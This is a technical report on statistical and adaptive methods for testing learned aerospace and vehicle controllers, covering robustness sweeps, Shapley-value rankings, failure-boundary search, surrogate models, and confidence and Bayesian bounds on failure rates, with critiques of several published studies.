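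A Latin hypercube design is much less likely to find a failure that requires a combination of conditions. There are 25 pairs of intervals, and the five runs above cover five of them. If the controller fails only when altitude and speed are both in their top intervals, the design has a 1 in 5 chance of including that pair. Five independent random runs have almost the same chance, 1 − (24/25)⁵, or 18.5 per cent. In 2 of the 120 possible orders, speed also rises or falls steadily with altitude, so the tester could not tell which of them caused a failure. To avoid this, testers usually generate several designs and keep one in which the factors are nearly uncorrelated.

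### An emergency descent from 30 kilometres

*Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (Raz, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early framework for mapping the limits of a learned aerospace controller. The framework combines disturbance tests, an analysis of which inputs influence the commands, and a comparison with a known optimal solution. The example is a simulated passenger vehicle without thrust that has an emergency at an altitude of 30 kilometres and a speed of 3 kilometres per second. It must descend to 3 kilometres and level out as quickly as possible.

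Once a second, the policy receives the time, altitude, speed and flight path angle (the angle between the direction of travel and the horizontal) and outputs an angle of attack between −20° and 20°. Training used 500,000 rollouts of up to 50 seconds. Starting conditions were random, with standard deviations of 5 kilometres in altitude, 0.5 kilometres per second in speed and 2.5° in flight path angle.

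Six test cases followed:

| Test | What the testers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One start value at a time, by up to 40% | At ±30%, failures only from high altitudes |
| 2 | Start values drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, 50 runs per cell | Full success up to 5% in altitude, 10% in flight path angle and 20% in speed |
| 3 | A fixed wrong command for 5 seconds | Target reached if it came in the first 20 seconds; failure after 25 seconds |
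| 4 | A random error in each command | No harm at ±2°; a failure at ±4°, after 1,000 runs |
| 5 | A false altitude reading for 10 seconds | Little effect in the first 20 seconds if the error was less than twice the altitude; failure between 20 and 40 seconds |
| 6 | False altitude readings at random times, 0.5 to 3 times the observed value, for 5 seconds | At least one failed descent |

The vehicle tolerated larger changes in the one-factor sweep than in the Latin hypercube runs. In the sweep, it reached its target despite a 30 per cent change in speed or flight path angle, but in the Latin hypercube runs it succeeded every time only up to 20 per cent for speed and 10 per cent for angle. The Latin hypercube runs may have included harmful combinations of changes, or may simply have covered more points. Raz and colleagues do not separate these explanations, but could do so by rerunning each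 failed start with all but one of its values reset to nominal.

The altitude limit of 5 per cent, or 1.5 kilometres from the nominal 30, is surprisingly narrow compared with the training range. Starting altitudes in training had a standard deviation of 5 kilometres, so more than three quarters of the flights started further than 1.5 kilometres from the nominal altitude. The policy therefore failed from some starting altitudes well inside the range on which it had trained. Thinner air probably contributes to the failures from high starts. At 36 kilometres the air is about 40 per cent as dense as at 30, so the same angle of attack turns the vehicle more slowly.

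The percentages for flight path angle are harder to interpret, because the nominal angle is 0° and 10 per cent of zero is zero. The study does not define them. They may be percentages of 20°, since the 5.33° standard deviation used to generate the second test is the same fraction of 20° as the other two standard deviations are of their nominal values. In that case 10 per cent means 2°. A tester would have to settle this before turning the results into a requirement for the vehicle, and would also need more runs, because 50 successes in 50 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

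The disturbance tests show that failure also depends on when an error occurs. The same five-second command error was harmless early in the descent but fatal late in it. Raz and colleagues point out that the policy changes its command often after 20 seconds, so an override is then more likely to replace a command that matters. A late error also leaves less time for correction. If testers had injected every fault at the start of the flight, they would have concluded that the vehicle tolerates all of them.

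Raz and colleagues computed the optimal solution, the fastest descent, numerically from the equations of motion. This descent took 27.1 seconds, whereas the policy took 35.5 seconds from the same start, or 31 per cent longer. The optimal solution holds the angle of attack at −20° for more than half of the descent and then raises it to 20° to level out. The policy was less aggressive at first. Some difference is inevitable, because the optimal solution could change its command continuously and the policy only once a second. But the policy had an easier task, because its final flight path angle only had to be within 5° of level.

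This comparison covers only the nominal start, where the policy succeeded. It would be more useful at the starts where the policy failed. If the optimal method found a safe descent from 38 kilometres, the failure there would come from the policy, and better training might remove it. If no safe descent existed, the vehicle's own limits would cause the failure, and no controller could prevent it.

The study later led to a journal article, *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*, in *IEEE Transactions on Aerospace and Electronic Systems*. The article adds references on neural-network guidance for atmospheric entry and asteroid landing, and on the stability of networks that imitate optimal controllers. This report uses the limits from the 2022 conference paper.

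### What Shapley values measure

Disturbance tests show where a policy fails but not which inputs led to the wrong command. To rank the inputs by influence, Raz and colleagues used Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. Applied to a policy, the method assigns each input a share of the difference between the policy's output at one moment and its average output.

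Let v(S) be the expected output when only the inputs in a set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output when i becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. For M inputs this is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

For example, suppose a policy has two inputs, altitude and speed, and its average command is 0°. The expected command is 6° when only the altitude is known, 2° when only the speed is known, and 10° when both are known. Altitude adds 6° if it comes first and 8° if it comes after speed, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, 7°. Speed adds 2° if it comes first and 4° if it comes after altitude, so its Shapley value is 3°. For any network, the Shapley values add up to the difference between the command and the average command,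 which is 10° here.

A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other recorded flights. Raz and colleagues drew on about 39,000 data points from 1,000 descents, using 999 descents as background and one as the flight to explain. Filling the gap this way can create states that no real flight would produce. Time and altitude are closely linked during a descent, but the software may combine an altitude of 29 kilometres with a time of 34 seconds. The network's response to such a state still affects the ranking.

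Altitude ranked first, followed by speed, time and flight path angle. This seemed to agree with the Latin hypercube runs, in which starting altitude had the greatest effect on success. But in the fifth and sixth tests, false altitude readings often did little harm, which Raz and colleagues called counterintuitive. Their explanation is that a false reading changes only the policy's input, while a different starting altitude changes the flight itself. They also mention that the simulator calculated the reward from the true altitude, but this cannot have affected the descent, since a trained policy with fixed weights does not use the reward.

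Their main explanation is right but incomplete, and the timing of the failures makes it more specific. Early in the descent, the vehicle has to lose height quickly whether it is at 28 kilometres or 22, so a false altitude reading may hardly change the command. Even if it does, the policy has time to correct the error when the true reading returns. Near the end, the altitude determines when to pull up, and a mistake of a few seconds can make the vehicle miss its target. A Shapley value measures how far an input moves the command, but not how much a wrong command matters at that moment or whether the vehicle can recover.

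The published values also have a problem of their own. For six moments of one successful descent, Raz and colleagues list the commanded angle of attack and the four Shapley values. The last column below adds these up:

| Command | Time | Altitude | Speed | Flight path angle | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8° | 0.34 | 1.28 | 3.67 | 0.28 | 5.58 |
| −10° | 0.16 | 1.87 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 5.58 |
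| −10° | 0.16 | 3.35 | 1.92 | 0.15 | 5.58 |
| 0° | 0.15 | 3.84 | 1.42 | 0.17 | 5.58 |
| 0° | 0.13 | 5.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 5.58 |
| 20° | 0.11 | 5.37 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 5.58 |

The Shapley values in every row have the same sum. Since Shapley values add up to the output minus its average, the output under analysis must have been the same at all six moments. The command, however, ranged from −10° to 20°, so the analysis does not seem to have explained the command. One possible cause is that Raz and colleagues scaled the inputs to between 0 and 1 for this analysis. If the network had been trained on unscaled values, it might have returned the same output every time. The ranking is weak evidence about this policy until somebody repeats the analysis. The result that high starting altitudes cause failures comes from the flights, so it does not depend on the ranking.

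Shapley values can help find mistakes in a network, such as heavy reliance on an input that should not matter. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies them to a drone guidance policy that uses depth images, citing their mathematical guarantees as the reason. These guarantees cover how the method divides the output among the inputs, not the safety of the flight.

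A more direct check is to change an input and fly the vehicle. Raz and Miller (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals*, acknowledged that influence rankings do not show what happens when an input is absent. They suggested testing this by removing the highest-ranked input, or by making the lowest-ranked one the only input. If altitude dominates, a policy without it should fail often, while one without the flight path angle should hardly change. A year later, under the same title, Raz (2023) still described this approach as work in progress, noting that existing examples concerned single decisions such as mortgage applications and that its value for real-time systems with noisy inputs remained to be explored.

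### Following the failure boundary

Every design so far fixes its test points in advance, so a tester may use most of the runs deep inside a region where the controller always passes or always fails. An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next point, and concentrates on places where the outcome changes. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) provides a well-documented example. The controller it tests drives a car and did not come from reinforcement learning, but the search would work the same way for a flight controller.

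The manoeuvre is a J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180° and continues forwards in its original direction of travel. The controller is a schedule of five phases, each with fixed commands for steering, throttle, brake and gear. Language-model agents had developed this kind of schedule by revising it after each simulated attempt, always on dry asphalt and from the same initial state. The outcome depends largely on the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to counter-steer.

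Under these development conditions, the reported success rate was 90.11 per cent. Chandra Shekar and colleagues then varied six factors:

- weather, at four levels that also set the road friction;
- the wait between placing the car in the simulator and starting the manoeuvre, from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds;
- the speed threshold, at 6, 10, 14 or 18 metres per second;
- the heading threshold, at 75°, 90° or 105°;
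- day or night;
- the time for which the simulation continues after the manoeuvre, at three levels.

This makes a grid G of 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 conditions. To pass, the car had to turn 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller was active. In the last half second it could rotate at no more than 20° per second, and its direction of travel had to be within 15° of its heading. The car passed 195 of the trials, or 16.9 per cent.

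On a grid, the definition of the boundary has to use neighbouring points. Let A(p) be 1 if the controller passes at point p and 0 if it fails. Chandra Shekar and colleagues define the failure region as F = {p ∈ G : A(p) = 0}. The boundary ∂F consists of every point p with A(p) = 1 that has a failing neighbour one level away along some axis. Their search for it has four stages:

1. **Corners.** The search tests every combination of the lowest and highest levels. Weather has no natural order, so it does this for all four kinds of weather. The other five factors give 2⁵ = 32 corners each time, or 128 trials.
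2. **Bisection along edges.** When two tested points differ in only one factor and one passes while the other fails, the search tests the point halfway between them. It repeats this until the pass and the failure are neighbours. This took 60 trials.
3. **Interior probes.** The search tests the central levels of every factor, in case something happens there that the corners do not reveal, and bisects around these points too. There were 32 probes.
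4. **Tracing the safe zones.** The search tests every untested neighbour of each passing point. If a neighbour passes, the search tests its neighbours as well, until tested points surround every passing point. This took 411 trials.

The second and fourth stages repeat until they produce no new points. For example, if a car passes with a speed threshold of 6 metres per second and fails at 18, with everything else equal, bisection tests 10 next. If the car passes at 10, bisection tests 14, and a failure there places the boundary between 10 and 14. This saves little with only four levels, but with 1,000 it would locate a single change in ten tests instead of up to 1,000.

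Chandra Shekar and colleagues had already run the full grid, so they could replay the search on the recorded results to check what it would have found. The search stopped after 631 trials, 521 (45 per cent) fewer than the full grid, and found 181 of the 195 passing conditions. The 14 it missed were in two small, isolated groups, both with a heading threshold of 75°, and with speed thresholds of 14 and 18 metres per second. The car passed 12 of 96 trials at one of these settings and 2 of 96 at the other. The search had sampled 36 and 32 of these trials, and every one had failed.

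These mistakes are cautious ones for a tester who wants to know where the controller is safe, because the search left out some conditions that would have passed. Missing a pocket of failures would be much worse. The fourth stage gives some protection against this because it tests every grid point in each safe zone it enters. However, this exhaustive testing means the saving might not carry over to a good flight controller. The search saved trials by skipping the inside of the failure region, which covered 83 per cent of this grid. If a controller passed in 95 per cent of a connected grid, the fourth stage would have to test nearly all of it. Tracing the failure zones instead could miss an isolated pocket of failures, just as this search missed the safe islands.

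Chandra Shekar and colleagues included day or night and the extra simulation time as checks, expecting neither to affect the manoeuvre. The pass rate was 16.8 per cent by day and 17.0 per cent at night, and varied as little with the extra time. Dropping both factors after a brief check would have reduced the grid to 192 conditions, less than a third of the number the adaptive search used. Flight testers can also drop factors this way, provided they check that each has no effect in several parts of the grid and not only at the baseline.

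The results also show that one-factor sweeps can miss combinations of thresholds at which the car passes. With a speed threshold of 10 metres per second, the car passed between 37.5 and 56.2 per cent of trials at each of the three heading thresholds. With a speed threshold of 6 metres per second, it passed no trials at a heading threshold of 90° but 43.8 per cent at 75°. A tester who varied one threshold at a time from a baseline of 10 metres per second and 90° would not have tried 6 metres per second with 75°, and would naturally conclude that the car never passes at 6 metres per second.

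The searchers' premise that failures tend to occur at the extremes was only partly true. With a heading threshold of 105°, the car always failed at 6 and at 18 metres per second but often passed at 10. Bisection between those two corners would never have started, because both failed, which is why the searchers also probe interior points.

Measures of coverage can also overstate how thorough a search was. This search tested every level of every factor, so it had a perfect score on an index that counts levels, but four well-chosen trials could achieve the same score because no factor has more than four levels. The search found 92.8 per cent of the boundary points, which is a more informative measure, but a tester can calculate it only after running the full grid. It also follows from this figure that all 195 passing conditions were boundary points, so at this spacing each was one step away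 from a failure.

The trials show that the controller depends heavily on its initial state and switching thresholds, which tests under the development conditions could not have revealed. But the drop from 90.11 to 16.9 per cent does not measure how much worse the controller would do on ordinary roads. Two of the factors are the switching thresholds themselves, so many trials tested versions of the schedule that nobody had recommended. No trial passed after a wait of 0.5 seconds, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator had placed it on the road. A car on a real road would rarely start like that. Without those trials, the pass rates at 10 metres per second rise to between 50 and 75 per cent. Only 4.9 per cent of the fog trials passed, compared with 22.6 per cent in rain, where the road was more slippery. The cause is unclear because the car was already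 rolling when the fog trials began.

The map depends on the pass criterion. The simulator's built-in score accepted any turn within 25° of 180° and kept measuring after the controller had handed back control. By that score, the best setting was 18 metres per second with 105°, which succeeded in 54.2 per cent of trials. No trial with that setting passed the stricter test, because the controller typically handed back control at 158° and the car coasted the rest of the way.

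### Predicting results between tested points

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the simulator. The tester fits it to the results so far and uses it to predict the margin at untested conditions. This is useful when each rollout takes hours to compute, or when the map has too many dimensions for a grid.

Gaussian processes are a common choice because each prediction comes with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The model assumes that nearby conditions have similar margins, and a function k(x, x′) sets how similar. A typical choice is k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²), where σ is the typical size of the margin and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which two margins stay related. Let y be the list of measured margins, K the table of k-values between all pairs of tested points, and k(x) the list of k-values between a new point x and the tested ones. If the tests have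 no noise and the average margin is zero, the prediction and its variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y and s²(x) = σ² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

The estimated boundary is where μ(x) = 0, and the estimated chance that the controller fails at x is Φ(−μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tester runs the next rollout where the predicted result is least certain, which is where |μ|/s is smallest, then adds the new result to the model and repeats the process. The aim is to locate the whole boundary, whereas a directed search for failures is meant to find the worst conditions.

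The predictions depend strongly on the length scale, which is an assumption about how quickly the margin can change. For example, suppose an aircraft has a margin of 0.4 in a crosswind of 10 metres per second and −0.2 at 20, and σ is 0.5. With a length scale of 10 metres per second, the model predicts a margin of 0.11 at 15 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.09 and a failure chance of about 10 per cent. With the same two test results but a length scale of 3 metres per second, the predicted margin is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.47, and the failure chance is 46 per cent.

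Testers usually estimate the length scale from the data, which works well if the margin changes at a similar rate everywhere, but a learned controller's margin may not. The emergency-descent policy picks its command from a fixed set once a second, so two starts a few metres apart can lead to different commands and then to increasingly different flights. The margin can also jump. In the J-turn trials, 299 cars turned by less than 30°, while the successful ones clustered around 180°. A smooth curve through both groups would predict turns of about 90° in between, which the car may never make. The curve can also overshoot on either side of a jump, which moves the estimated boundary.

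A jagged boundary causes the most trouble when it leaves small pockets that contain no test points. The search by Chandra Shekar and colleagues missed islands of this kind. They did not fit a surrogate model, but a Gaussian process trained on the 36 failures around the larger island would probably have predicted failure throughout, with high confidence, although 12 of the 96 conditions there passed. If passes and failures were reversed, the model would predict with high confidence that a dangerous pocket was safe. The rule for choosing the next test would make such errors harder to find, because it sends new runs to places where the model's uncertainty is high and avoids places where the prediction is wrong but the uncertainty is low.

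Testers can guard against this by holding back some randomly chosen runs and comparing them with the predictions. If the model predicts a 2 per cent chance of failure for a group of conditions but 10 per cent of the held-back runs there fail, its uncertainty estimates are too narrow. The check is good at exposing a poor length scale but often misses small pockets of failure, because a hundred random runs have less than a 10 per cent chance of hitting a pocket that fills a thousandth of the space.

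## Bounding the failure rate from a limited number of runs

A tester estimates the failure probability by drawing conditions at random from the stated distribution, running the controller n times and counting the failures. A map of the failure region does not give this probability. The count is often zero. In the emergency-descent study, for example, the policy reached its target in all 50 runs for some groups of conditions. Fifty successful runs put an upper bound on a policy's plausible failure rate, but do not prove that it never fails.

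### When every run succeeds

If the failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that fails 10 per cent of the time would complete only about one in 200 sets of 50 runs without a failure, so 50 successes in a row are strong evidence against that rate. A controller that fails 1 per cent of the time would complete 61 per cent of such sets without a failure, so the same result is only weak evidence against a 1 per cent rate.

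The usual convention is to rule out every p for which a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 50 this is 5.8 per cent, so the success rate is at least 94.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will get one that is too optimistic in at most 5 per cent of tests. It does not mean that this particular controller has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough.

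Solving for n instead gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. It takes 2,995 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 billion to show one below 1 in a billion.

### When some runs fail

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson extended the same reasoning to any number of failures. With k failures in n runs, the upper limit is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of only δ, the permitted error. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistics software can calculate. For a two-sided interval, the tester replaces δ with δ/2 in the upper limit, and the lower limit is the failure probability at which k or more failures would have a chance of δ/2. Two failures in 50 runs give an estimate of 4 per cent, with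 a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 13.7 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is 12.1 per cent.

Each failure makes the test considerably longer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), gives misleading results for reliable controllers. After 50 successes in 50 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

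Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive the upper limit on a robot policy's failure rate and show that it does not depend on the robot's complexity. The calculation uses only the numbers of passes and failures, so a walking robot and a pendulum need the same number of runs. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) objects that the Clopper–Pearson bound is loose and can require more rollouts than necessary. The objection has some merit, because failures come in whole numbers and the bound is therefore usually conservative. But Vincent and colleagues cite a proof that no method improves on the one-sided bound without adding randomness to the calculation, and few certification authorities would welcome a result that depends partly on chance.

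A policy can also fail the test when its measured failure rate is below the limit. GS and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots with several algorithms, ran each policy 10,000 times per noise setting, and required a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. A run failed if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded its safety budget. One policy for a small car failed in 4.60 per cent of runs, but they rejected it because the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was 5.10 per cent. They wanted 90 per cent confidence across all nine noise settings at once, so they allowed each setting only a ninth of the 10 per cent chance of error (the Bonferroni correction), which raised the bound. For a single setting, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent and the policy would have passed.

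### Starting from a prior

Bayesian inference gives the probability that the controller meets the requirement, which many people want to know and a confidence bound does not give. It requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed about the success rate before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. With this prior, the updated distribution after s successes and f failures is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f.

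With a uniform prior on the success rate, if all n runs succeed, the probability that the true success rate exceeds 95 per cent is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This is about 43 per cent after 10 successes in 10 runs and about 99.997 per cent after 200 in 200, although the observed success rate is the same. The uniform prior has the effect of one extra successful run, so the Bayesian and classical results nearly agree when every run succeeds.

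A uniform prior on the success rate carries assumptions, although it looks neutral. Before any test, it gives a 5 per cent chance that the success rate exceeds 95 per cent, and a one-in-a-billion chance that the failure rate is below one in a billion. A tester with good reason for more optimism, such as experience with earlier versions, might start instead from a Beta distribution with parameters 19 and 1, which has a mean of 95 per cent. After ten successes in ten runs, the probability that the success rate exceeds 95 per cent is then 77 per cent, compared with 43 per cent under the uniform prior. After 200 successes in 200 runs, it is above 99.99 per cent under either prior. People are most tempted to use a prior when they have few runs, which is also when the choice of prior affects the result most.

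*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) identifies the need for a complete prior as a practical obstacle, because few assessors can justify a whole curve. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the least favourable one. For a required bound b and n runs without failure, that prior puts all the favourable probability exactly at ε and the rest just above b, so the confidence that the requirement holds is at least

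θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

A controller might be required to have a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 runs, with a target of 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that it meets the target needs 830 runs without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence that it meets the requirement. One who starts at 50 per cent needs 3,270, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs 5,710. Anyone who argues for the 830-run test needs evidence for the 90 per cent starting confidence that does not come from those runs.

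### Approving a landing controller

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) turns the uniform-prior calculation into a decision rule and applies it to twelve versions of a learned landing controller. The simulator is deliberately simple, with a vehicle that moves in two dimensions and a policy that controls thrust and pitch. Starting altitude, speed and pitch vary at random, as do sensor noise, actuator response and outside disturbances.

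A landing counts as safe only if, at touchdown:

- the position is within 0.20 of the target;
- the vertical speed is at most 0.15;
- the pitch angle is at most 0.10 from level;
- the horizontal speed is within 0.15 of its target value;
- the contact reading of each landing leg is at least 0.50, on a normalised scale.

Jiang and Yang give no units for the first four limits, so readers can't tell from the study how gentle a landing must be to count as safe.

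The controller must have a safe-landing probability of at least 95 per cent. After each run, the tester updates q, the probability that the controller meets this requirement. The tester approves the controller if q reaches 0.95, rejects it if q falls to 0.05, and otherwise continues testing. No decision is possible before run 30, when four failures are enough for rejection. Testing ends at run 100.

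Ten of the controllers came from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Jiang and Yang saved a copy after every million training steps. The other two came from soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Dally and van Kampen used for their business jet. The success rates and the values of q for a full set of runs are in the middle columns:

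| Controller | Safe landings | q | Run at which testing stopped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | 41.3% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
| PPO, 3 million | 82.1% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 4 million | 78.9% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 5 million | 79.4% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 6 million | 88.6% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
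| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | Undecided |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 9 million | 88.9% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | Undecided |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

Jiang and Yang compare their Bayesian rule with a simpler one that approves any controller whose observed success rate exceeds 95 per cent. The simple rule would have approved the last PPO version, although there was only a 57 per cent probability that it met the requirement. This was the only one of the twelve cases where the simple rule would have approved a controller that the Bayesian rule did not. Most of the others were rejected mainly because they landed badly, rather than because of statistical caution.

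Higher reward did not always mean safer landings, which is a more useful finding for anyone who trains such controllers. Reward generally rose during PPO training, but the share of safe landings fell from 89.8 per cent at 2 million steps to 78.9 per cent at 4 million, and from 94.1 per cent at 7 million to 87.2 per cent at 8 million. Some high-reward flights also ended in unsafe touchdowns. This can happen because reward accumulates over the whole descent, so the reward from a smooth approach can outweigh a pitch angle slightly over the limit at the end.

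Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Under the stated rule, a controller with no failures reaches approval at run 58, and one with a single failure at run 92 at the earliest, so approval at run 74 is impossible. The values of q for the three best controllers match 94, 96 and 99 successes in 100 runs, but success rates of 94.1 and 95.7 per cent cannot come from 100 runs. They may come from a larger set, in which case q leaves out some of the evidence. If the 95.7 per cent came from 1,000 runs, for example, the probability for the last PPO version would be about 83 per cent instead of 57. The rule is sound enough to reuse, but the stopping points need checking before anyone cites them as evidence that sequential testing requires fewer runs.

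### What makes the bounds wrong

All of these calculations assume independent runs. Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 landings with ten recorded gust histories, using each for 100 landings. If the gusts determine the outcome, the tester has effectively made ten tests. If no landing fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 26 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent. GS and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the simulator and drawing new start states and noise before every run. It is much harder to avoid in real flights, because flights on the same afternoon share the weather, the battery and the sensor calibration.

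Salako and Zhao studied how to assess a system when its test runs may not be independent. Their model has one parameter for the overall failure probability and another for the chance that a failure follows a failure. In some scenarios, a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with some, because a long series of successes can also occur when outcomes are strongly linked and the system has not yet entered a stretch of failures. A few scattered failures are evidence against such links. They also found that an assessor with too little initial confidence can lose confidence as successes accumulate, which makes the test pointless.

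Stopping when the result looks good is a subtler error. Suppose a controller's true success rate is exactly 95 per cent, Jiang and Yang's limit. If the tester makes 100 runs and then approves the controller only if it failed at most once, the chance of approval is 3.7 per cent. If the tester checks after every run, as their rule requires, the controller can also be approved by succeeding in all of its first 58 runs, and the chance rises to 7.8 per cent. With no maximum number of runs, it would be higher still. The Bayesian probability q remains correct however often the tester looks, provided the prior is correct, but it does not guarantee a regulator that at most 5 per cent of borderline controllers will pass. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they have not measured how often their rule approves bad controllers.

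The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who wants to stop early can plan a few looks at the results and divide the permitted error among them. With five looks at 1 per cent each, the tester needs 4,603 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 for a single look at 5 per cent.

Choosing the best of several policies causes a similar problem. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a hundred identical policies, each tested on its own runs. One of them will get an unusually good result by luck, and its bound will be too optimistic. With ten identical policies that each fail 6 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one completes 50 runs without failure, and the tester would then claim a failure rate below 5.8 per cent. Vincent and colleagues show that the bound for the best of m candidates still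 holds at confidence 1 − δ if the tester calculates each bound with an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). For ten candidates and 95 per cent confidence, this is 0.51 per cent, and 50 runs without failure then give an upper limit of 10 per cent. It usually takes less testing to choose the winner first and then test it on new runs, because the bound from those runs needs no correction.

More runs do not correct a failure rate measured under the wrong distribution of conditions. In the tests by GS and colleagues, a policy that steered a simple robot to a goal failed in 2.87 per cent of runs without noise and passed. With random noise added to its commands, scaled to 10 per cent of their range, it failed in 2.96 per cent. With the same level of noise added to its observations as well, it failed in 68 per cent. Each figure comes from 10,000 runs and is precise to within about a percentage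 point, but the three apply to different operating conditions.

Vincent and colleagues also give a correction for the difference between simulation and reality. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the tester adds α to the upper limit. After 2,995 runs without a failure, and with α at 1 per cent, the limit is 1.1 per cent, and more simulated runs cannot bring it below 1 per cent. The tester also has to justify the choice of α, which Vincent and colleagues admit may be difficult, and without flight data that choice is a guess.

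### One policy or the training method

A bound for one set of weights does not apply to the policy that the same algorithm would produce with another random seed. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm for each robot, all with seed 0, so their results can be used to certify or reject those policies but not to determine which algorithm is safer. The ten PPO landing controllers do not represent ten seeds either, because each developed from the one before.

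If a manufacturer will install one frozen network, that network's own runs are the relevant evidence, even if other training seeds did badly. Results across seeds matter if the manufacturer plans to retrain for each new airframe, or if someone wants to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

For such claims, each training run counts as one trial. If three policies from three seeds all meet the requirement, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the method's success rate is only 37 per cent, however many flights each policy made. Showing that the method succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time requires 59 seeds with no failures. The 1,000 successful training runs reported in *RAPTOR* would raise the bound to 99.7 per cent, provided that the quadrotors were a random sample of those on which people will use the method.

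Pooling the flights hides the difference between policies. Suppose five seeds produce policies that fail 2, 5, 3, 40 and 4 times in 1,000 flights each. The pooled rate is 54 in 5,000, or 1.1 per cent, with an upper limit of about 1.4 per cent, but four of the policies fail at most 0.5 per cent of the time and the other fails 4 per cent of the time. Chance can't explain this gap, since the standard error for 1,000 flights at the pooled rate is only 0.3 percentage points. A useful report gives the failures and runs for every seed, including the training runs that learned nothing, along with the median and worst failure rates and the number of seeds that met the requirement. It also explains how the developer chose the saved version from each run, and confirms that the developer didn't use the test flights to make that choice.

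### Extreme reliability

Passenger aircraft must meet far stricter limits than 1 failure in 1,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the traditional requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

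They then examine two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment they analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to remove one failure can change its behaviour on every other input.

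The other approach is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote and each fails once in a million executions, the chance that two fail on the same execution is about 3 in a trillion, provided that they fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Showing that shared errors are rare enough would take as much testing as bounding the failure rate directly. Policies trained in one simulator will probably share errors too, because none of them has been trained on whatever the simulator leaves out.

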